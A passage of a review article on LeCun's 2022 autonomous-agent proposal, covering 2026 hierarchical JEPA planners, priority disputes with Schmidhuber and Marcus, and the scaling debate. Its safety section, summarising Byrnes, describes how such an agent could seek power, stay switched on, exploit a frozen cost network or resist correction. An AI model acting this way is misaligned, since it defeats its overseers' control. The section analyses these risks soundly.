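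A more basic gap is that LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals. This is a problem for anyone trying to build the agent, and LeCun himself calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. Malcolm Lett made the same criticism in a 2024 blog post on Medium, *Critical review of LeCun's introductory JEPA paper*. According to Roynard, Lett also objects to the comparison of Mode-1 and Mode-2 with Kahneman's two systems, and argues that H-JEPA is incompatible with predictive coding, a theory of how the brain processes its inputs. Those two objections mainly concern LeCun's parallels with human thought.

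LeCun also acknowledges that he does not know which of his ways of limiting z is best, and that he describes no mechanism for systematically exploring z's possible values. His first question is whether anyone can build an H-JEPA and train it from video. Three systems from 2026 provide a partial answer.

### Two levels with a shared representation

The robot system V-JEPA 2 needed people to supply pictures of the intermediate stages of moving an object. To move a cup, a robot may first have to reach away from the cup's destination, which can make the scene look less like the picture of the goal.

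*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* introduces HWM, a system that adds a second, longer-range world model. For the robot, the researchers took clips of up to four seconds and picked three moments from each, the middle one at random. The new model learned to predict the representation at each moment from the earlier ones and the actions in between. Another network compressed those actions into four numbers, called a macro-action. During planning, the top level searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal picture, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for the original model.

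The researchers applied the same idea to DINO-WM for pushing a block and to PLDM for navigating mazes. The table compares success rates with one level and with two.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot moves a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot opens or closes a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Simulated block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Simulated block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
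| Unfamiliar maze, nearest goals | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar maze, farthest goals | 44% | 83% |

The robot figures come from 50 trials for each object and 35 for the drawers. On the simulated tasks, two-level planning could match the success of one-level planning in as little as a third of the time. When the researchers roughly doubled the size of the one-level model for pushing blocks, its success rate at 50 steps fell from 55% to 35%. The rate with two levels was 78%.

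They also compared HWM with π₀.₅-DROID, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. π₀.₅-DROID moved the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%, after training on far more data than HWM. HWM received its goal as a picture, so the two tasks were not quite the same.

When people gave the one-level robot planner a picture of the gripper at the object as a subgoal, it succeeded in 80% of trials with both the cup and the box. The original world model could therefore predict the necessary movements well enough, but the planner had lacked a subgoal. HWM found its own subgoals and recovered most of this performance.

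The top-down procedure also had the weakness LeCun predicted. When macro-actions had more than four numbers, the top level usually made sensible plans, but the lower level had more trouble reaching the subgoals. Macro-actions with four numbers worked best for the robot because they guided the top level towards subgoals that the lower level could reach directly. The researchers suggest letting the lower planner's results influence the choice of subgoals, which would be a step towards joint optimization.

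### A separate representation for each level

HWM's levels share one representation, so the top level cannot drop details the way LeCun intended. Six months later, some of the same researchers, including LeCun, removed this restriction in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). They trained up to four levels together, each with its own encoder and predictor. SIGReg, the regularizer from LeJEPA, prevented collapse at every level. In the simulated tasks, each level took steps twice as long as the one below.

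The system checks a low-level plan against a subgoal by passing the predicted low-level state through the higher level's encoder and measuring the distance between the result and the subgoal. The lower level therefore has to match only what the higher level represents. This is close to the conditions LeCun places on low-level states.

The clearest gains came in a simulated maze where the agent controls a four-legged robot. The success rate rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The three-level planner also used less computation than the one-level planner. A three-level version with a shared representation, like HWM's, had a success rate only a little over half as high as the 73%.

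Zhang and colleagues then tested what information each level kept by training small networks to recover facts about the scene from that level's representation. The robot's position in the maze was easy to recover at every level, but the pose of its body and legs became harder to recover at higher levels. In another environment, the higher levels lost the position of a dot that occasionally jumped to a random place. LeCun had hoped for this kind of abstraction, but it appeared only where some things changed much faster than others. In the object-handling tasks, the levels kept much the same information.

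An abstract representation can help even without subgoals, because it gives a better measure of how far away the goal is. To isolate this effect, the researchers planned with the lowest-level model alone but measured the distance to the goal at a higher level. In the maze, this method had a 31% success rate with the two-level system, compared with 39% for full hierarchical planning. With the three-level system, it reached at most 22%, compared with 73% for full hierarchical planning. The subgoals therefore accounted for most of the gain from the third level.

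The levels also learned best from different data. Zhang and colleagues trained two levels separately on recordings of the maze robot. The success rate was 67% when the lower level learned from random exploration and the upper level from purposeful movement, but 2% when they swapped the recordings. Klindt and colleagues' results had suggested that world models learn better from exploration than from purposeful movement, but this may be true only of the lower levels.

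Higher levels need longer recordings, which can be a practical obstacle. In the block-pushing task, many recordings were too short for the three-level model, which was trained on only 58% as many clips as the one-level model and performed poorly.

The researchers also trained the system on DROID, a collection of recordings of real robots in many different rooms. At first the encoder's representations captured the room but left out the robot arm, the same bias toward unchanging backgrounds found in earlier JEPAs. The researchers then added a training term that required the model to infer the robot's action from two consecutive representations. With this change, two-level plans followed the human operators' movements more closely than one-level plans did and took less computation, though none of these plans were run on a robot.

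The answer to LeCun's question about video is so far a partial yes. Both HWM and this system learned from images, but they also needed records of the robot's actions. Zhang and colleagues leave learning a hierarchy from video without recorded actions to future work.

### Replacing the search with learned proposals

Searching at every level is slow. In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the gradient search took about 97% of the running time of H-JEPA models on long tasks. They kept the trained world models unchanged and replaced most of the search with networks that propose plans. The top level receives 32 proposals and each lower level 16, and they use the world model to pick the one with the lowest predicted cost. This goes further than using a policy network to supply an initial plan, because usually no search follows.

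The researchers trained the proposal networks to find plans that had a low predicted cost. To discourage plans that exploit errors in the world model, they also trained the networks to propose actions similar to recorded ones. In the main version, the top-level network proposes one macro-action at a time and receives the predicted result before proposing the next.

With three levels in the maze, success rose from 59% to 81%, and the time per attempt fell from 84 seconds to 6. The 59% baseline is lower than Zhang and colleagues' 73% because Li and colleagues trained their own copies of the models, so the gain over the best published H-JEPA result is smaller. With two levels, success at pushing a block rose from 41% to 65%. Planning was about 10 to 19 times faster across the long tasks. Training each proposal network took up to 3.6 hours on one graphics processor.

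Less searching can work better, apparently because the search exploits the world model's mistakes, as in one-level planning. In a test on the block-pushing task, the model gave an expert's recorded actions a median cost of 215. It gave the plans from the gradient search a cost of only 17, yet those plans succeeded in just 42% of attempts. The learned proposals had a predicted cost of 74 and succeeded in 48%, though the difference in success rate is too small to be conclusive. Adding five steps of gradient search to the proposals lowered their predicted cost further but brought no reliable gain.

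Better proposals can't repair a bad world model. With four levels, every planner failed almost completely at pushing the block.

### How much of LeCun's design the systems contain

| Part of the 2022 design | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate representation at each level | No | Yes | Yes, from H-JEPA |
| Learned subgoals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
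| Joint search across levels | No | No | No |
| Sampled latent variables | No | No | No |
| Configurator | No | No | No |
| Intrinsic cost | No | No | No |

LeCun expected the configurator to break a task into subgoals, but in these systems the top-level planner finds the subgoals by planning towards a picture of the goal. A person still has to supply that picture and choose how many levels to use and how far ahead each one plans. The systems also lack an intrinsic cost, which would give them aims of their own. They minimize the distance to the goal, and many aims, such as never letting the battery run low, are hard to express as a picture.

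As with the one-level JEPAs, the lack of sampled latent variables did little harm in these tests because almost nothing unpredictable affected the tasks. For example, the randomly jumping dot never got in the agent's way, so the higher levels could safely ignore it.

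## How researchers judged the paper's originality, safety and case against scaling

LeCun invited comments on the paper so that he could revise it, but no revision seems to have followed. LeCun (2026) still presents the 2022 paper as his long-term vision in *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, and links to the same OpenReview page.

The best-known comments on OpenReview came from Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group developed the LSTM, a neural network that Google and Facebook used for translation in the 2010s. He wanted LeCun to credit earlier research, much of it by Schmidhuber himself. Press coverage was kinder. MIT Technology Review summarized Heikkilä and Heaven's (2022) article, *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI*, by saying that LeCun used old ideas to sketch a fresh path but raised as many questions as he answered.

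### Who had the ideas first?

Schmidhuber titled his 2022 critique *LeCun's 2022 paper rehashes but does not cite essential work of 1990-2015*. *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990-1991* (Schmidhuber, 2019), a survey of his group's early work that he keeps updating, dates two relevant ideas to 1990: planning with a learned world model, and using gradient descent to find subgoals. In 1991 he also described a stack of networks whose higher levels work on slower time scales. The stack resembles H-JEPA in this respect, but its higher level deals with whatever the lower level failed to predict, while H-JEPA's higher level drops whatever it can't predict far ahead.

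LeCun answered Schmidhuber's critique on OpenReview in July 2022. DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument* quotes him as refusing a "sterile dispute" over the critique's 160 references. LeCun traced differentiable world models to optimal control and named several researchers who had trained neural networks as world models in the late 1980s, before Schmidhuber. This answers the claim about world models in general well, but it doesn't address subgoals or JEPA.

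LeCun and Schmidhuber also disagree about what earns credit. LeCun told ZDNET that having an idea is only the first step, followed by a toy problem, a real problem, a theory and a working product. Schmidhuber replied that whoever popularizes a method should get credit for popularizing it, and its inventor for inventing it. He added that LeCun could hardly disclaim priority after listing his "main original contributions". In the version on OpenReview, the phrase is only "main contributions".

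Schmidhuber wrote in a March 2026 note, *Who invented JEPA?*, that JEPA is "essentially identical" to predictability maximization, a method he had published with Daniel Prelinger in 1992.

Schmidhuber and Prelinger (1992), in *Discovering Predictable Classifications*, start from the words "Henrietta eats". A listener can't predict the next word, but can predict that it will probably name something to eat. Their system looks for categories like this one, which are predictable but still informative. One network, T2, turns its input into a short list of numbers. Another, T1, sees a related input and predicts T2's output rather than T2's input. T2 learns by minimizing

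εM + (1 − ε)D

M is the squared distance between the prediction and T2's output. D is a penalty that falls as T2 gives different inputs more distinct outputs, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between M and D. T1 minimizes only the first term. Without D, both networks could always output the same constant, which LeCun calls collapse.

In one experiment, each "sentence" had two symbols. The first was a, b, c or d, and the second was one of two variants of the first, such as a1 or a2 after a. T1 received the first symbol and T2 the second. In all ten runs, T2 learned to give a1 and a2 the same output and to distinguish them from the other three pairs. It discarded the one detail that couldn't be predicted from the first symbol, as LeCun wants a JEPA's encoder to do with moving leaves.

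| | Schmidhuber and Prelinger, 1992 | LeCun, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system predicts | The other network's output | The representation of the other input |
| Networks | Two, one of which encodes and predicts in a single step | Two encoders and a separate predictor |
| Protection against collapse | Several options, including high variance, reconstructing the input, and outputs that can't be predicted from one another | VICReg's variance and covariance terms, without reconstruction |
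| Several possible outcomes | Grouped into one category | Grouped, or told apart by a latent variable z |
| Actions and planning | None | The predictor receives actions, and the agent plans with it |
| Levels | One | Several, in H-JEPA |
| Experiments | Toy problems with a few bits of input | None |

The training principle is the same, but LeCun's design has a separate predictor. Schmidhuber and Prelinger considered adding one but decided that it would only complicate their system, and for learning categories they may well have been right. LeCun's agent could not plan without the predictor, because it is the part of the world model that takes in the action and the latent variable.

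Michal Valko, who led the team behind BYOL, sides with Schmidhuber. BYOL is a 2020 method that prevents collapse with the same moving-average trick as Meta's first JEPAs. In the online notes *Self-Supervised Learning*, rajatkb quotes Valko as saying that "the JEPA lines are instantiations of PMAX", short for predictability maximization. Valko also calls Barlow Twins, another modern method, "literally" the section of Schmidhuber and Prelinger's 1992 work on Infomax, a technique for maximizing information. This overstates the similarity, because Schmidhuber and Prelinger explain in that section why they did not use Infomax.

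They credit Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton's 1989 work with the idea of finding representations that are informative and predictable from each other. Their own system solved Becker and Hinton's test problem without having to train one layer at a time.

LeCun has not answered the comparison in detail. He first responded with a joke, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces, that he had invented everything because he had written f(x) = 0 in high school and every theory is a special case of it. According to DeSegur, he wrote on LinkedIn in April 2026 that neither man had invented world models and that "ideas are a dime a dozen".

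Schmidhuber is right that LeCun should have cited the 1992 paper. LeCun listed JEPA among his contributions, and a general disclaimer of priority does not show readers where an idea came from. DeSegur also found no citation of the 1992 paper in the main JEPA papers published since LeCun's. But "essentially identical" is accurate only for how a JEPA learns, not for the planning agent that LeCun wanted to build around it.

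The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained instead that LeCun hadn't acknowledged him for making the same points first. *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (Marcus, 2022) sets seven of LeCun's remarks to ZDNET beside things Marcus had written. For instance, LeCun said that a ladder won't get you to the moon, an image Marcus had used about deep learning in 2012. Marcus thinks LeCun reached the same conclusions on his own and doesn't allege plagiarism. He objects to the lack of acknowledgment especially because LeCun had called Marcus's 2018 paper "mostly wrong".

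LeCun had also told ZDNET that Marcus had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI, and Marcus sent the site a list of five. The parallels Marcus draws are mostly about what deep learning lacks, such as common sense and reasoning, and have little bearing on JEPA. To fill these gaps, Marcus favors adding explicit symbols and rules, while LeCun hopes to get reasoning without them.

Marcus later wrote in *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun became sharply critical of language models only after ChatGPT overshadowed Meta's models. LeCun praised a Meta language model in November 2022, but he had already argued, in the paper and to ZDNET, that such models were not enough. Marcus himself quoted LeCun saying so in a 2022 essay.

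### Would a fixed cost make the agent safe?

LeCun makes the intrinsic cost impossible to train so that the agent can't drift towards bad behavior, but this also means that training can't correct the cost if it is wrong to begin with. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) builds on this point in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post on LessWrong. Byrnes takes the design seriously as a possible route to powerful AI, but he objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost to make such an agent controllable or kind, and that the paper spends only a few sentences on the question.

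Some of the drives LeCun suggests could work against human control. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people don't recharge it. Drives based on pain and curiosity could cause similar problems. Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out would not be enough, because an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has resources. The agent may also need curiosity to learn at all.

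LeCun also suggests drives that would make the agent care about people, such as finding their joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. He doesn't say how to compute them, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame for things like whether someone nearby is happy or is praising the robot. The designers train a network to reproduce these ratings, then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. But the network might also give excellent scores to a room of people who are strapped to their beds on a permanent heroin drip and thanking the robot for it.

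The ratings cover only situations that people have seen, while the agent searches for whatever scores best. The agent in the earlier example lives on a line and should be at position 2. Suppose its cost is a trained network that correctly returns (s − 2)² between positions 0 and 4, where it had training data, but wrongly returns −10 at position 50. An agent that can move only a few steps will behave perfectly. One that can plan a trip to position 50 will go there, because the network returns a lower cost there than at the goal. Better planning makes the mistake more dangerous, and tests on the weaker agent would not have revealed it.

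The critic is a second possible source of error. It learns from past experience to predict the intrinsic cost, and the agent relies on it to judge plans unlike anything it has tried. Even if the intrinsic cost is perfect, the agent may choose a plan because the critic underestimates its cost.

Small systems already show the mechanism Byrnes describes. In several of the planning experiments above, longer searches found plans that scored highly under the world model but failed in the simulator. The errors were in the world model, not the cost function, and they did no harm beyond misplacing a block.

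One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost takes the agent's representation of the world as input, not raw video. Byrnes granted that this might help the frozen network generalize, but saw two new problems. People would have to label representations they can't read, and the representation keeps changing as the agent learns, while the cost is supposed to stay fixed. If component 7 represents a person's distress today and the lighting next year, the unchanged cost will measure lighting instead of distress.

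Another commenter proposed making the world model learn slowly enough for the cost module and the people overseeing the agent to keep up. Its higher levels might hardly change over five years. This would make the agent more predictable but give up much of the quick learning that motivated the design.

Byrnes does see one advantage in LeCun's approach. The world model and the critic are separate parts with known functions, so researchers can at least plan interventions on each, even if the numbers inside are hard to interpret.

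The configurator creates another safety problem because it sets the weights of the cost terms, and a term for human pain has no effect if its weight is zero. LeCun recognizes this danger but doesn't say how to limit it.

LeCun's main answer is to add what he calls guardrail objectives. In his 2026 slides, the planner searches for actions that accomplish the task while satisfying these guardrails, which it checks at every predicted state and every level of the hierarchy. This has an advantage over relying on training a network to behave well, because the agent can reject a bad plan before acting on it.

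The slides describe the guardrails both as constraints and as costs, which leaves unclear how firm they are. Suppose plan A has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 6, while plan B has a task cost of 10 and breaks no guardrail. A planner that adds the costs will choose A, with a total of 8 against B's 10, but one that treats the guardrail as a hard limit will choose B.

Even a hard limit works only if the world model predicts the harm and can represent it. LeWorldModel's representation kept the position of a robot's gripper but almost nothing about its rotation, so a guardrail against pointing a knife at someone would have little information about where the knife was pointing. Guardrails suit dangers that are easy to measure, such as excessive force or speed near a person. They do not answer Byrnes's objection, because a guardrail against manipulating or harming people in unforeseen ways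 needs a definition of such behavior, which the intrinsic cost also lacks.

LeCun replies to this kind of argument that nobody solves safety in advance. On Twitter he compared it to making turbojets reliable, which takes continual refinement. Byrnes worries that if researchers finish everything except the cost module, they will know how to build a capable agent with no regard for people before they know how to build a kind one. Engineers can refine engines because they can inspect the failures and try again. The two men disagree about whether researchers could do the same with an agent capable of resisting correction.

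### Is scaling language models enough?

In the 2022 paper, LeCun gives two reasons why larger language models will not lead to human-level AI. First, they work with tokens, discrete units such as words or pieces of words, which suit text better than continuous signals such as video. Second, their reasoning is very limited because they have no latent variables with which to search for a good course of action. He adds that specifying a goal while the model is in use is "essentially impossible".

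LeCun told ZDNET that scaling was "necessary but not sufficient", and that any system with common sense would be big.

The argument about reasoning and goals has not held up. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and the model receives a goal at the start of each one.

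The same month, Scott Aaronson described AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent, a function of a matrix, with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, with a version that a computer can check.

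In slides from April 2026, LeCun says that AI cannot solve new problems at first sight and that agents based on language models have "no reasoning", though he acknowledges that AI writes code and wins the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither complaint is tenable for mathematics after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, since there was no earlier proof to imitate.

LeCun could fairly answer that today's agents are more than scaled-up versions of the models he criticized, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, let them write out long chains of reasoning, and give them tools. So scaling alone may have been insufficient, but these additions are not the latent-variable search he considered necessary.

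He was equally skeptical of the idea that "reward is enough", which he associates with David Silver of DeepMind. He told ZDNET that reinforcement learning would end up as a "cherry on the cake", with most learning coming from observation. Language models partly support his prediction, since they learn from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, but reinforcement learning has turned out to play a large role in their training.

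The argument about continuous data is still open, and software and proofs can't settle it. LeCun has made it the center of his case. In his slides, he asks why AI can win the Olympiad but not clear a dinner table, which a ten-year-old can do without training. He also compares how much data language models and children receive. A language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, so the child has received 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data.

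This comparison measures the amount of sensory data without accounting for how much of it is useful. Most of those bytes record the kind of detail that LeCun designed JEPA to discard, and a byte of text usually contains more useful information than a byte of video.

The robot experiments do not yet clearly favor either side. The two-level JEPA planner and π₀.₅-DROID did about equally well at moving a cup, and neither is close to clearing a table. Fully autonomous cars would not settle the matter either, because LeCun told ZDNET in 2022 that an enormous engineering effort might well produce them even if they lacked common sense.

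LeCun's advice has become more categorical. In 2022 he thought language models might be part of a future intelligent system. In his 2026 slides, he tells anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, and to abandon generative models and, for the most part, reinforcement learning. He would keep reinforcement learning for correcting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

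LeCun has also built a company around this view. By March 2026 he had left Meta, raised about a billion dollars and set up a headquarters in Paris, as Braham (2026) recounts in *LLMs or World Models*. The company, AMI Labs, intends to build agents that plan with world models, and hopes in the long run to become the main provider of intelligent systems. Its plans include robots, but LeCun also proposes in his slides that hierarchical JEPAs could learn to predict how machines such as the Airbus A380, which has 25,000 sensors, respond to an intervention, and eventually how human cells and organs do.
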